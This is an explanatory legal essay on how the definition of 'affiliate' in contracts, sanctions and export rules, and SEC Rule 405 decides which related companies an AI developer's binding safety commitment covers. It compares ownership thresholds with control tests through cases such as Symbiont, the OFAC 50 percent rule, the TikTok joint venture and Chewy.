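# Ownership thresholds and control tests: defining "affiliate" so that AI safety commitments follow the work

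## What does the word "affiliate" decide in a binding commitment?

In company law, an affiliate is a person or company tied to another closely enough that a rule or promise counts the two together. The word appears in securities law, bank regulation, merger agreements and, more recently, AI safety law. Each document defines how close the tie must be. For an AI company that has bound itself to a safety commitment (the "committed developer"), that definition determines which other companies' work the promise covers. The definition has this effect only in a binding instrument, such as a contract, charter, settlement or statute.

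The definition matters because a developer's researchers, computing capacity and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) can move to another company, while the commitment stays with the company that made it. The developer might hand the work to a minority-owned partner, in which it holds less than half the votes, or set up a joint venture owned with another business. Its founders or investors might also form a new company after the commitment takes effect and do the work there.

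### Why the promise stays behind

Each company is a separate legal person. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court called it long settled that separately incorporated organizations are separate legal units with distinct rights and obligations. Even if a parent company owns every share of a subsidiary, each has its own property, debts and contracts.

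A contract binds the people who make it. The standard statement of this rule comes from *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it "goes without saying" that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". An employee of the restaurant chain had agreed to settle any dispute in private arbitration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, had made no such agreement, so it could sue the chain in court and seek money for the employee.

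Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* (2021) states the general US principle that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiaries do. A plaintiff can overcome this by proving that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent or was its alter ego, meaning that the two were not separate in fact, but the threshold is high. Someone who finds a developer's partner ignoring the developer's safety commitment therefore starts from a weak position, unless the commitment's text covers the partner.

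The law does not forbid such reach. Pargendler (2024), in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness*, argues that lawyers conflate two meanings of "separate". A company is separate from its shareholders in that it has its own rights and duties, but that does not mean the law insulates it from them, or should, in every context. Limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, does not settle whether another rule should look through the company to its owners. An affiliate definition does so deliberately, and its drafter has to specify how far it reaches.

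### Where power over a company comes from

It is hard to say how far a commitment extends because power over a company has several sources, and different people can hold them. A share is a unit of ownership that usually carries a vote, but a company can issue shares with ten votes each or with none, so the investor who supplied most of the money may hold few of the votes. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. An investor may also negotiate the right to name a director regardless of how many votes it has.

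Contracts can also be a source of control, even for a party that owns no shares. A lender or supplier might obtain a veto right, which lets it block a decision but not impose one. A company that depends on one supplier for its computers has reason to listen to that supplier, even if no document mentions control.

A joint-venture agreement of 2016 shows how drafters try to catch all this in one clause. It came before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the disputes between US companies, in *Symbiont.io v. Ipreo Holdings*, and the Delaware court's 2021 opinion sets the clause out in full. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company in question, anyone the company controls, and anyone under common control with it (directed, that is, by the same third person). The clause then gives three alternative meanings of control:

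- the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting securities, by contract or otherwise;
- ownership of at least 50% of the stock or other ownership interests;
- for a partnership or limited liability company, control of the general partner or managing member, the person who runs it.

The first is a control test, worded much like the one in SEC Rule 405, a US securities regulation. The second is an ownership threshold. The two can produce different results for the same company. An investor with 30% of the stock and a contract to run the business meets only the control test. An investor with half the stock and no say in anything meets only the ownership threshold, because the threshold in this clause counts ownership interests and doesn't mention votes.

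### What drafters use the definition for

Some instruments count affiliates together when deciding whether a company meets a threshold. Suppose a statute applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a developer earning $600 million splits itself into two companies earning $300 million each. Neither company meets the threshold alone, but both do if the statute combines the revenue of affiliates. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI developers, uses the word "affiliate" this way.

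Most of the difficulty lies in a second kind of clause, in which the developer promises to follow certain safety practices and to make its affiliates follow them too.

A third kind of clause restricts dealings with companies outside the group, and the definition of "affiliate" determines which companies those are. For example, a developer might promise not to transfer model weights to any company other than an affiliate unless the recipient first accepts the same safety terms. If a document uses one definition throughout, adding minority-owned partners to it strengthens a promise to make affiliates comply but weakens the transfer restriction, because those partners can then receive the weights without accepting the terms.

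### Promises about companies the developer cannot direct

A company can make its affiliates comply with a commitment only if it controls them. Mondaq's *Don't Purport to Bind Third Parties to Your Contract*, a drafting guide for lawyers, discusses the common clause in which a company agrees not to compete and to "cause" its affiliates not to compete. The company can do this for its subsidiaries, but not for its parent or for sister companies under the same parent, because it has no power to direct them. The usual definition of affiliate nevertheless includes all three.

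So it matters which company has power over the other, and a committed developer can be either the investor or the company invested in. As the investor, it may have votes, board seats or contract rights that it can use to make a partner comply, and the dispute will be about whether it has enough of them. As the company invested in, it may have a large backer with AI laboratories of its own. The direction problem arises if a broad definition makes that backer an affiliate, because the developer would then have promised the good behaviour of a company that can replace the developer's management.

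Two Delaware cases show how courts have treated the word. In the first, the private equity firm Blackstone formed a shell company, Aladdin, to buy Alliance Data Systems, which owned a credit card bank. Aladdin signed the merger agreement, but Blackstone did not. The federal bank regulator would not approve the purchase unless Blackstone promised the bank some financial support. Blackstone refused, the deal fell through, and Alliance Data sued for a $170 million termination fee. In *Alliance Data Systems Corporation v. Blackstone Capital Partners V L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Strine (2009) dismissed the claim. He held that Blackstone owed nothing under an agreement it had not signed, and that Aladdin had promised only its own reasonable best efforts to win the regulator's approval.

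Another sentence in the same agreement weakened Alliance Data's case. In it, Aladdin promised to make Blackstone do whatever was necessary to get antitrust approval, including selling other holdings. Aladdin made no such promise for bank approval, and Strine would not read one into the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that June. A court would read an AI safety commitment signed by one operating subsidiary the same way, and would not add a promise about the parent that the text doesn't make.

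*Symbiont* had the opposite outcome because the text did contain such a promise. Symbiont, a software company, and Ipreo, a financial data company, had formed a joint venture to build technology for syndicated loans (loans shared among several lenders). Each agreed that neither it nor its affiliates would do that kind of business except through the venture. In 2018 a much larger company, Markit, bought Ipreo for $1.855 billion. Markit already owned the dominant service in the field and did not intend to run it through the venture. Its lawyers had flagged the risk from the clause before the purchase, but Markit went ahead.

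Ipreo argued that the clause could not bind Markit, which had never signed it, and could not require Markit to change its business. "Both propositions are true, and both are irrelevant," the Delaware court replied. Ipreo had promised that no affiliate would compete. Markit had become an affiliate and was competing, so Ipreo was in breach from the day the purchase closed. The judge cited Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that a person can validly promise that it will rain tomorrow. A promisor is usually in breach if the promised event does not happen, even if they had no power over it.

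A company can therefore accept liability for far more than it can make happen. Weil, a law firm that wrote about the *Symbiont* decision for private equity clients, distinguishes binding an affiliate from becoming liable for what the affiliate does, and *Symbiont* is only about the second. (Skadden's *Which Affiliates Are Bound by Restrictive Covenants Hinges on the Language* (2021) describes the restriction as enforced "against a nonparty", which is less precise than the opinion, because the breach was Ipreo's.) A business partner who has lost sales may be content with money from whoever made the promise. But a safety commitment is usually meant to ensure that somebody runs the tests or holds back the model, and a damages claim against the developer does not make its parent do either. The claim is also worth no more than the developer can pay. Alliance Data had guarded against that risk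 by obtaining a separate guarantee of the fee from a Blackstone fund.

Investors can foresee the liability. The agreement in *Symbiont* excluded Ipreo's private equity owners from its definition of affiliate, and Weil describes such exclusions as common. A large backer of an AI developer would have good reason to ask for one.

The safest option is to have the company in question sign the contract, even for limited purposes, as the Mondaq guide suggests. Failing that, the guide recommends defining what "cause" requires (for instance, that the promisor use whatever contract rights it has against the other company) or specifying a consequence for the signer if the other company misbehaves.

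Courts occasionally hold a company to a contract that someone else signed. Adams on Contract Drafting's *An Update on Making the Benefits of a Contract Available to Members* discusses a 2016 Delaware ruling against a company called Spectocor. The contract defined its "Parties" to include affiliates, and the man who signed for another company also controlled Spectocor. Those facts are narrow, and the ruling would be hard to extend to a partner whose own management never agreed to anything. Dickinson Wright's *Collateral Exposure of Non-Signatory Affiliates in Commercial Contracts* warns that loose phrases such as "the company and its affiliates" leave courts or arbitrators to decide who is covered, often years later and without evidence of what the parties meant.

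### A percentage or a judgment

Drafters can decide in advance which companies count as affiliates, which legal theorists call a rule, or leave the decision for later, which they call a standard. An ownership threshold is a rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a control test is a standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of when costs arise. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to decide in advance what the law requires. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people working out how to behave and for the judge who applies the standard to what they did. The cost of creating the law arises once, but the later costs recur each time the question comes up, so the choice depends heavily on frequency. Suppose a precise affiliate definition costs $200,000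 more to negotiate than a vague one and saves $20,000 in legal work on each transaction. It pays for itself after ten transactions. A securities regulation that thousands of companies apply every year would reach ten almost at once, but a single developer's safety commitment may face only a handful of relevant deals, which on cost alone favours the standard.

Kaplow also argued that when people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. An AI developer can check a 50% threshold against a list of shareholders before it signs a partnership. Under a control test, it may get an authoritative answer only from a court, and by then the partner may have trained and released the model.

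A rule is not always simpler than a standard. Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. An ownership threshold can run to pages if it specifies how to count options, indirect holdings and non-voting shares, while a control test may fit in one sentence.

A common objection to precise rules is that they are easy to avoid. A company that wants to keep a partner outside a 50% threshold can buy 49% and obtain the rest of the influence it wants by contract. Standards can also be avoided, because the developer knows how it works with its partner and a regulator or court has to find out, but the developer cannot be sure that it has escaped. The clause in *Symbiont* combines some of the advantages of rules and standards by joining its tests with "or". An owner at 50% is covered without further argument, and one that drops to 49% still has to show that it does not direct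 the company.

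## How do ownership thresholds work, and how do companies stay below them?

Applying an ownership threshold means comparing how much of a company the developer holds with a number in the contract. The drafter first has to decide whether a holding exactly at that number meets the threshold, how to count shares that the developer holds through another company, and whether to add up the holdings of different owners.

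Much of the published guidance on these questions comes from sanctions law. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" people and companies. Americans must freeze their property and may not do business with them. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company also counts as blocked if blocked people or companies own 50% or more of it, even if OFAC has not listed it.

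### Counting to 50 percent

Suppose a committed developer, D, and a chipmaker each own half of a new company. The company is D's affiliate if the definition covers companies of which D owns "50 percent or more", but not if the wording is "more than 50 percent". Equal splits are common in joint ventures because neither partner wants to be the junior one, so this choice of wording can decide whether the commitment covers a laboratory. OFAC uses the first wording and the UK's Russia sanctions regulations use the second. A company exactly half owned by a sanctioned person is therefore blocked in the United States but falls outside the ownership test in Britain. Like OFAC, the US merger notification rules set the threshold at 50 percent or more, treating that share of a corporation's voting securities as control.

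The date on which ownership is measured also matters. If D holds 50 of a partner's 100 shares and the partner sells five new ones to another investor, D's holding falls to 50 out of 105, or 47.6%. D has sold nothing and probably works with the partner as before. AI companies raise money often, so a holding that is exactly at the threshold is unlikely to stay there. A drafter can address this by keeping any company that has met the threshold covered until D sells its shares.

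Thresholds are harder to apply to chains of companies. Say D owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B. One way to measure D's interest in B is to multiply the two stakes, which gives 25%, well below a 50% threshold. The other way is to count everything A owns as D's, because D owns enough of A to meet the threshold. D is then treated as owning A's full 50% of B, which makes B an affiliate of D.

Now say D owns 50% of X and 10% of Y, and X owns 40% of Y. D meets the threshold at X, so X's whole 40% counts as D's. Adding D's own 10% gives 50%, so Y is an affiliate. Multiplying the stakes would give 10% plus half of 40%, or 30%. OFAC (2014) uses the look-through method, and its published FAQs include both structures, with a blocked person in D's place.

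Multiplication gives D's share of the profits, so 25 cents of every dollar that B pays its owners would eventually reach D. But A casts all its votes in B as one block, and whoever runs A decides how to cast them. A safety commitment is about who decides how to build and release a model, so look-through is the better approximation. Look-through is still inexact, because an owner with exactly half of A can block A's decisions but can't dictate them, and the error grows with the length of the chain. After four 50% links, D's share of the profits is only 6.25%, but look-through still treats the last company as D's.

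Look-through doesn't always reach further than multiplication. Suppose D owns 49% of X, X owns 50% of Y, and D owns another 30% of Y directly. Multiplication gives D 24.5% plus 30%, or 54.5%, which puts Y over the threshold. Under look-through, X's shares in Y don't count because D owns too little of X, so D has only 30%. A developer might be able to keep a whole group of companies outside its commitment just by keeping its stake in the top company below the threshold.

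A company can also stay below a threshold when its shares are split among separate owners. Under OFAC's earlier guidance on the Russia sanctions, two blocked persons could own 30% each of a company without blocking it, because OFAC did not add their stakes together. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes how the office reversed that position in August 2014. Adding the stakes makes sense in sanctions law because every one of those owners is a target. For a safety commitment, the useful total is the developer's shares plus those of its founders, its parent and any funds it manages. If a developer owns 20% of a partner, a founder owns 20% and the developer's venture fund owns 15%, they hold 55% together, though none of them would meet the threshold alone.

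### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

In 2025 a second US agency adopted the Treasury's threshold, which shows why a government would want one and how it burdens the people who have to apply it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not a separately incorporated subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless the Bureau listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to change this because a listed company could form a new foreign company and obtain the goods through it. The Bureau would then have to find the new company and publish another rule to list it, and the owner could form another. A safety commitment that binds only the company that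 signed it has the same gap.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, put a foreign company under the Entity List restrictions if listed companies together owned 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. In the Bureau's example, two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so C is restricted, even if A and B are unrelated. C owns 50% of Company D, so D is restricted too, although A and B's combined indirect interest in D is only 25% (half of 50%).

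The Bureau also warned exporters that a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or directors in common with one, was a "red flag" that called for more checking. An interagency committee could still list a company by name if listed owners held less than 50% of it. An exporter that knew its customer had a listed owner but couldn't find out the percentage had to determine it, apply for a licence or identify an exception before shipping. Liability was strict, so the Bureau could penalise an exporter for an honest mistake about who owned its customer.

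The new rule gave exporters many more companies to check. WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese business ownership, counted roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule reached, although its total includes companies that have closed. The Bureau conceded in the Federal Register notice that checking ownership would take exporters more time and money than searching for names, especially where a listed company is privately held. It also conceded that the government's own screening list would no longer be complete. It expected that exporters' experience with OFAC's rule would make the change easier.

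The US-China Business Council (2025), whose members are around 270 American companies that do business in China, disagreed. It told the Bureau that companies were pausing or ending sales, including those of ordinary medical goods, because they could not get the ownership information.

The Council also objected to the threshold itself. Two unrelated listed companies with 30% each would bring a joint venture under the rule even though neither runs it, while a single listed company with 49% and special rights to run the business would not. The Council proposed applying the rule only where one listed company owns at least half of the business or otherwise controls it. The mismatch between the threshold and control is real, but the proposed control test would require exporters to judge from outside who directs a Chinese company, when their main complaint was that they couldn't identify its shareholders.

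The same comment, which complained that the Bureau's method was unclear, shows how easy the calculation is to get wrong. In the Council's example, listed company A owns 30% of X, company B owns 25% of X, and another listed company, C, owns half of B. The Council counted only half of B's 25%, for a total of 42.5%. Under the Bureau's method, C's half of B is enough to bring B under the rule, so all of B's 25% counts and the total is 55%. The Council made this mistake even though the Bureau's notice included a worked example of an ownership chain.

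The rule was in force for six weeks. At the end of October 2025 the United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension among the American actions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Kharon, said it was in exchange for China suspending its rare earth licensing regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 and provided for its automatic return a year later.

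It did not return. On September 23, 2026, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their truce to January 10, 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to that date. On the day the Bureau's notice appeared, China announced that it would extend the suspension of its own measures by two months (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

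So the suspension is little evidence of whether 50% was the right number. The Bureau did not take the public comments into account in either suspension. A contract that defined "affiliate" by reference to the current version of the Commerce regulation would have lost its definition in November 2025 because of a negotiation about minerals and soybeans. Copying the regulation's wording into the contract avoids that problem.

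### Stopping just short

ByteDance's stake in TikTok's US business is the best-known recent example of a holding just under a threshold. In April 2024 a US law required the Chinese company to give up control of the app there or face a ban on its distribution. Under the law, a company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if persons based in an adversary country own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to such a person's direction or control. Whatever stake the seller keeps, a sale qualifies only if it also rules out any continuing operational relationship between the US app and its former affiliates under adversary control, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos and agreements to share data.

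ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the joint venture that took over in January 2026, according to the venture's announcement, which its investor Silver Lake published. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX have 15% each, and that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors have 30.1%. Together, ByteDance and those affiliates hold half of the venture. But the statute adds up only the stakes of owners from adversary countries, so an American backer's shares do not count.

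Only part of the work moved to the venture, which is responsible for data protection, the security of the algorithm and content moderation. ByteDance still runs commercial activities through other US companies, which it wholly owns, according to a letter to staff from TikTok's chief executive, summarised in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement largely follows Project Texas, a 2023 ByteDance proposal that failed to satisfy US politicians, and that the main difference is ownership.

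Anyone with a list of shareholders can check that a 19.9% stake is below a 20% threshold, but whether the two groups still have an operational relationship depends on facts about software, staff and contracts that outsiders mostly can't see. The law leaves that determination to the President. According to Global Trade Alert, an executive order of September 25, 2025 approved the plan as a qualifying sale. An AI developer could divide its work in a similar way, with a new partner holding the model and the developer's own subsidiaries keeping the customers. An ownership threshold would then cover the subsidiaries' sales staff but not the partner's laboratory.

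Sanctioned owners have had a stronger reason to get below an ownership threshold. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Oleg Deripaska, a Russian aluminium billionaire, and on En+, the holding company through which he controlled the aluminium producer Rusal. That December, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, told Congress in a letter that it would release the companies on terms that included Deripaska cutting his stake in En+ from about 70% to 44.95%. OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies on January 27, 2019.

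Cutting Deripaska's stake to 44.95% would have been enough if OFAC had looked only at the 50% threshold. But OFAC had listed En+ by name, so it could keep the company on the list until it was satisfied, and it also demanded terms about control. Deripaska could vote no more than 35% of the shares, independent trustees would vote the rest of his holding, and independent directors would form a majority of the board. OFAC evidently thought a 44.95% owner could still do harm. A party negotiating an AI safety commitment has similar leverage before it signs, but much less afterwards if the definition of "affiliate" contains only a percentage.

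Thresholds that require 100% ownership are the easiest to escape. The American pet-supplies retailer PetSmart had borrowed heavily, and its online subsidiary Chewy had guaranteed the debt. The loan terms released a subsidiary from its guarantee once PetSmart no longer wholly owned it. In June 2018 PetSmart transferred 20% of Chewy's shares to its own parent company and another 16.5% to a subsidiary outside the loan restrictions, and kept the remaining 63.5%. No outsider bought any shares, and the same private equity owners still controlled Chewy, but PetSmart treated the guarantee as released. Creditors fought the transfers, and PetSmart settled with its lenders in 2019.

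Lenders have since asked for "Chewy blockers", clauses that typically keep the guarantee in place unless the shares go to an unrelated buyer for a genuine business reason. A safety commitment that covers only "wholly owned subsidiaries" needs the same protection, and perhaps needs it more. Start-ups routinely give shares to their employees, and a laboratory that issues 1% of its stock to its researchers is no longer wholly owned.

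### When the regulator looks past the percentage

OFAC has long warned that its threshold does not protect a fake sale. In March 2026, its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* described sanctioned people who gave up property on paper but kept the benefit of it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through US banks.

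The guidance lists warning signs, including a price no independent buyer would have agreed to, a transfer to relatives or associates, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and the former owner continuing to help manage the property. No single sign is decisive. OFAC calls this a functional approach based on all the circumstances, which is close to the definition of a control test.

Legal advice that an investor was below the ownership threshold did not protect two investment firms from OFAC. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868 for managing money for the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov through his nephew, and for failing to comply with a subpoena. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had received similar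 advice and written assurances about its investor, and settled for $11,485,352 in December 2025. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* concludes that the threshold is now only the first step in an investigation.

The law firm Davis Polk is more critical, arguing that OFAC used to give the public a bright-line rule based on ownership alone and has weakened it without acknowledging the change. In the firm's reading, OFAC could now treat a company as blocked because a sanctioned person has some power to direct its assets, perhaps even if that person never owned half of it. Complex structures and family trusts often have innocent explanations, and OFAC has not explained how anyone can clear a company once a warning sign appears.

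This objection is serious for a bank that has to screen thousands of strangers, but it has less force in these cases. By OFAC's account, GVA's managers knew that the nephew was a front, and IPI's senior executives knew whose money they were taking. Both knew something that the shareholder list did not show. A committed developer likewise knows how it works with its partner. An affiliate definition could therefore keep the percentage threshold, which outsiders can check, and add a clause that disregards a transfer if the developer in practice still benefits from or directs what it transferred.

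### Adding a control test

The European Union and the United Kingdom explicitly combine ownership and control tests. Under guidance from the Council of the EU, an asset freeze covers a company if a sanctioned person owns half or more of it. The guidance also lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets, or a dominant influence under an agreement.

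The UK regulations set two alternative conditions. The first is met if the sanctioned person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. The second is met if it is reasonable to expect that the sanctioned person could, if they chose to, have the company run as they wish, by whatever means. An owner with 49% and a contract to run the business does not meet the first condition but probably meets the second.

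| Rule | Ownership line | Adds unrelated owners together? | Control test as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury sanctions | 50% or more | Yes | No, but OFAC disregards sham transfers |
| US Commerce Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more | Yes | No, but a large minority stake calls for more checks |
| US TikTok statute | 20% or more | Yes, if they are from adversary countries | Yes |
| EU asset freezes | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
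| UK Russia sanctions | More than 50% | Only if they act together | Yes |

The second UK condition solves the problem of the 49% owner but creates another, which three English cases exposed within a year. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, Russian banks were suing a businessman, Boris Mints, and others for fraud. The defendants argued that sanctions blocked the claim because sanctioned officials controlled one of the banks, which Russia's central bank owned almost entirely. The Court of Appeal held in October 2023 that the case could continue either way. It added that the words "by whatever means" made no exception for political power. The court accepted that on this reading Vladimir Putin, who is under UK sanctions, might control every company in Russia, and said that it was up to the government, which had written the words, to fix the problem.

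Those remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they did not bind other judges, but they alarmed people with Russian counterparties. The following month the British government said in guidance that it does not presume a private company to be under a public official's control merely because of where the company is based.

Also in November 2023, the High Court decided *Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa*. Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, had sued a buyer for unpaid debts. The buyer replied that it couldn't lawfully pay because Putin controlled Litasco. The judge rejected this because, in his view, the condition covers influence that a person already has over a company's affairs, not influence they could acquire by taking some further step. Putin might be able to take over Lukoil, but there was no evidence that he was directing Litasco's business.

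In *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (July 2024), the court had to decide whether Putin controlled Russian banks in liquidation that were creditors of a bankrupt businessman. It distinguished legal control from control in fact, and present control from potential control, and found on the evidence that he did not control the banks. The later decisions make the control condition much more workable than *Mints* had suggested, but it took two more lawsuits to reach that point, and each depended on evidence about a particular company.

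A head of state is an extreme case, but the phrase "if they chose to" would also cause trouble in an AI commitment. Suppose a start-up rents nearly all its computers from a developer. The developer could probably get its way on most things by threatening to cut off the supply, but may never have tried. On a broad reading, the start-up is an affiliate and has a safety obligation that neither company had in mind. On the *Litasco* reading, it is an affiliate only if the developer already has influence over its affairs. A drafter who borrows the UK wording should specify which reading applies.

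### What speaks for a percentage

Companies can avoid ownership thresholds in many ways, but thresholds still have real advantages, mostly for people outside the company. A bank, an exporter or a customer can compare a shareholding with a number without knowing how the owner and the company deal with each other, and any two people who calculate correctly will get the same answer. Davis Polk describes the Treasury's original rule as a deliberate choice to give up some reach in exchange for clarity.

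A lower ownership threshold, such as the 25% of any class of voting shares used in US bank law, would cover a 49% stake and bring in more partners. But companies can stay below a lower threshold too, as ByteDance did at 19.9%. Lowering the threshold also brings in more passive investments, where the developer has no way to make the partner run a safety test.

An ownership threshold reduces the need for inside information only if someone can see who owns what. American exporters complained about the Affiliates Rule largely because Chinese ownership records were incomplete or unobtainable, and privately held AI companies do not usually publish their shareholder lists either. A safety commitment has an advantage over an export regulation here, because the company making the commitment already has the information. The contract can require the developer to provide a current list of its holdings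 in other AI companies, including the ownership chains and calculated percentages, and to update it whenever a deal changes them.

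## What counts as control under SEC Rule 405?

A list of shareholdings shows who owns a company but not always who runs it. Rule 405 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the best-known US control test, therefore defines control without an ownership percentage. The joint-venture clause in *Symbiont* follows the rule's wording closely, and California's SB 53 borrows its formula for "affiliate". An AI safety commitment that defines "affiliate" in the usual way will probably raise the same questions about control that securities lawyers have argued over for more than eighty years.

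Those arguments began with share sales. A company that sells shares to the public must normally register them first by filing a detailed statement about its business with the SEC. The Securities Act of 1933 extends this duty to people who control the company. Campbell (1976), in *Defining Control in Secondary Distributions*, quotes a House committee's explanation that a seller in control can supply the information buyers need. But the Act does not define control. *Secondary Distributions and Brokers' Transactions*, a chapter of a 1969 SEC study, quotes a 1934 House committee report that said it would be difficult or impossible to list all the ways of exerting control. The SEC's definition has kept the same wording since at least 1976.

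### The two definitions, phrase by phrase

Under the current text of Rule 405 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a company's affiliates are the persons (including companies) that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Control means having, directly or indirectly, the "power to direct or cause the direction" of a person's "management and policies", whether through "the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise".

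Having the power to direct a company's management counts as control, even if that power is never used. A majority owner who leaves the managers alone still controls the company, because the owner could replace them. In *Pennaluna v. SEC* (1969), a federal appeals court said that control can exist even if nobody exercises it continuously or actively. It is less clear when power that someone could acquire later begins to count. Campbell gives the example of a lender whose loan can convert into shares, and whose power grows as conversion becomes a real possibility.

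"Direct or indirect" covers chains of companies, much as look-through does under an ownership threshold. If a committed developer, D, controls a holding company that controls a laboratory, D controls the laboratory too. "Cause the direction" covers an owner who never gives an order. D could control the laboratory by appointing its directors, even if D had no contact with its staff.

"Management and policies" is the hardest phrase, because the rule doesn't specify how much of either a person must direct. Campbell imagines a shareholder whose brother owns 75% of a company. The shareholder can persuade him to change the make of the company's cars and to fire one vice-president. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether that is control, and it doesn't list important decisions as the US foreign-investment rules do. But the phrase seems to refer to the business as a whole, so power over a single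 project would not normally be enough.

The phrase "by contract, or otherwise" means that control need not come from owning shares. A majority owner can put shares in a voting trust, whose trustee then votes them, or give a lender the right to vote them. "Otherwise" is open-ended, and courts have applied it to family ties, business relationships and jobs. The SEC could have set a percentage for control, as it did for other terms in Rule 405. A "majority-owned subsidiary" is one in which the parent has more than 50% of the votes, and a company is a shareholder's "associate" if the shareholder owns at least 10% of any class of the company's shares.

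Two companies can be "under common control" even if neither owns a single share of the other.

### How the SEC and the courts have applied it

Platforms Wireless owed 17.45 million unregistered shares to Intermedia, William Martin's consulting business. In January 2000, Martin transferred Intermedia to his former wife in a divorce settlement. Two months later he became chairman and chief executive of Platforms. Platforms then issued the shares, which went through Intermedia to a Platforms executive and a company linked to Platforms' finance chief. The recipients sold the shares to the public for $1,756,861. If Intermedia was an affiliate of Platforms, the sale required registration. Martin said Intermedia was not an affiliate because he had given it away.

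In *SEC v. Platforms Wireless Int'l Corp* (2010), Judge Gould ruled that Platforms and Intermedia were under Martin's common control. Martin had remained an officer of Intermedia and called himself its president. He had applied for a credit card on its behalf and held written authority to sell any securities it owned. In testimony he called the shares "basically stock that's mine". Martin replied that his former wife would have stopped him if he had tried to run the business, but he could not name an occasion when she had. Gould wrote that ownership is only one means of control and that several people can have control at once. An AI developer that sold all its shares in a laboratory but left its own chief executive in charge there would have the same difficulty denying control.

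Two older cases that Campbell discusses show how much the surrounding facts matter. In *Thompson Ross Securities* (1940), the SEC found that a man with 18% of the votes was in control. He was the company's president and largest shareholder, had run it for years, and held proxies (authority to cast other people's votes) for more than half the shares. In *United States v. Sherwood* (1959), a court found that a man with 8% was not in control. He had failed to get a representative onto the board and had fallen out with the dominant figure in management, whose consent he needed to free most of his shares for sale.

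The difference between 18% and 8% probably mattered less than the two men's relations with management. Harry Magnuson, whose sales were at issue in *Pennaluna*, held a nominal number of shares in a mining company and was neither an officer nor a director. The court still counted him as part of the controlling group. He sat on the boards of two companies that the mining company controlled, one member of the group was his lawyer, and the others had used him to place a large block of shares with friendly holders.

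Campbell sorts the evidence in such cases into ownership, management position, and personal or business relationships. Someone with none of these was unlikely to be found in control, someone with one faced a substantial risk of that finding, and someone with two or more was usually found in control. Securities Law Blog's recent *Who Is An Affiliate And Why Does It Matter* lists more detailed factors, such as whether anyone else has a larger stake, whether a creditor could seize the company's assets, and whether the person has tried to influence management and succeeded.

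### The 10% rule of thumb

Lawyers often treat 10% of the votes as a warning sign of control. Campbell found that the decided cases roughly supported this, although one commentator preferred 5%. The SEC's staff had raised no objection to unregistered sales by holders of 3.2%, 5.4% and 6.7%. Securities Law Blog traces the 10% figure partly to a separate provision that requires 10% shareholders to report their trades.

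The 10% figure has no legal status in the definition of control. The SEC's staff told one company, American Standard, that being a 10% shareholder, an officer or a director is one fact to consider and does not necessarily decide the matter. Companies have persuaded the staff that a 35% holder and a 30% holder were not affiliates, according to Securities Law Blog. An AI developer therefore can't assume that a 9.9% stake keeps a partner outside a Rule 405 definition or that a 12% stake brings the partner in.

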